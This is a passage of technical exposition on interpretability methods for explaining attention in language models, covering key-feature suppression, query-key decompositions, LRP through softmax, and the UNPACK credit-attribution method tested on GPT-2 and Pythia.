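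In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features in the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. Error terms hid much of how the model computed that feature.

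Their method explains the individual attention scores but not how positions compete for attention. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so a large term in one score may not explain why the model attended to that position. They also had to use features at every layer to keep the number of paths through attention heads manageable, and using those features made the steps through the MLPs nonlinear again.

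Two other methods isolate the parts of queries and keys that produce high scores. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the space of queries and keys into interpretable components.

Relevance can also pass through the attention weights. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that some versions of LRP for transformers freeze attention and normalisation, while AttnLRP also propagates relevance through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. The full gradient includes these routes too. In the two-token example, it captures the effect of raising the second token's score, which lowers the output at a rate of about 1.05. On an image transformer, however, the paper's method located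 objects better with frozen attention than with the full gradient through the attention block, scoring 0.711 against 0.624. This result favours frozen attention for locating objects, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the score doesn't test whether a map explains the attention.

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) follow credit backward through keys and queries as well as values, without training a replacement model. They tested their method, UNPACK, on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". On GPT-2 small, "Alice" received the most credit in 97% of cases. Simple copying could explain that, so they also compared the two mentions of "Bob". The first kept strong credit while the second lost it, as expected from earlier research showing that the model detects the repeated name and suppresses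 it. The pattern disappeared in control sentences with three different names and recurred in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The test is convincing because researchers already knew the mechanism, but the amounts of credit depend on a convention. One version of UNPACK sends credit only through the keys, while another splits it equally among the keys, queries and values. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, and, as with x1·x2, its value doesn't determine how to split the credit between them.
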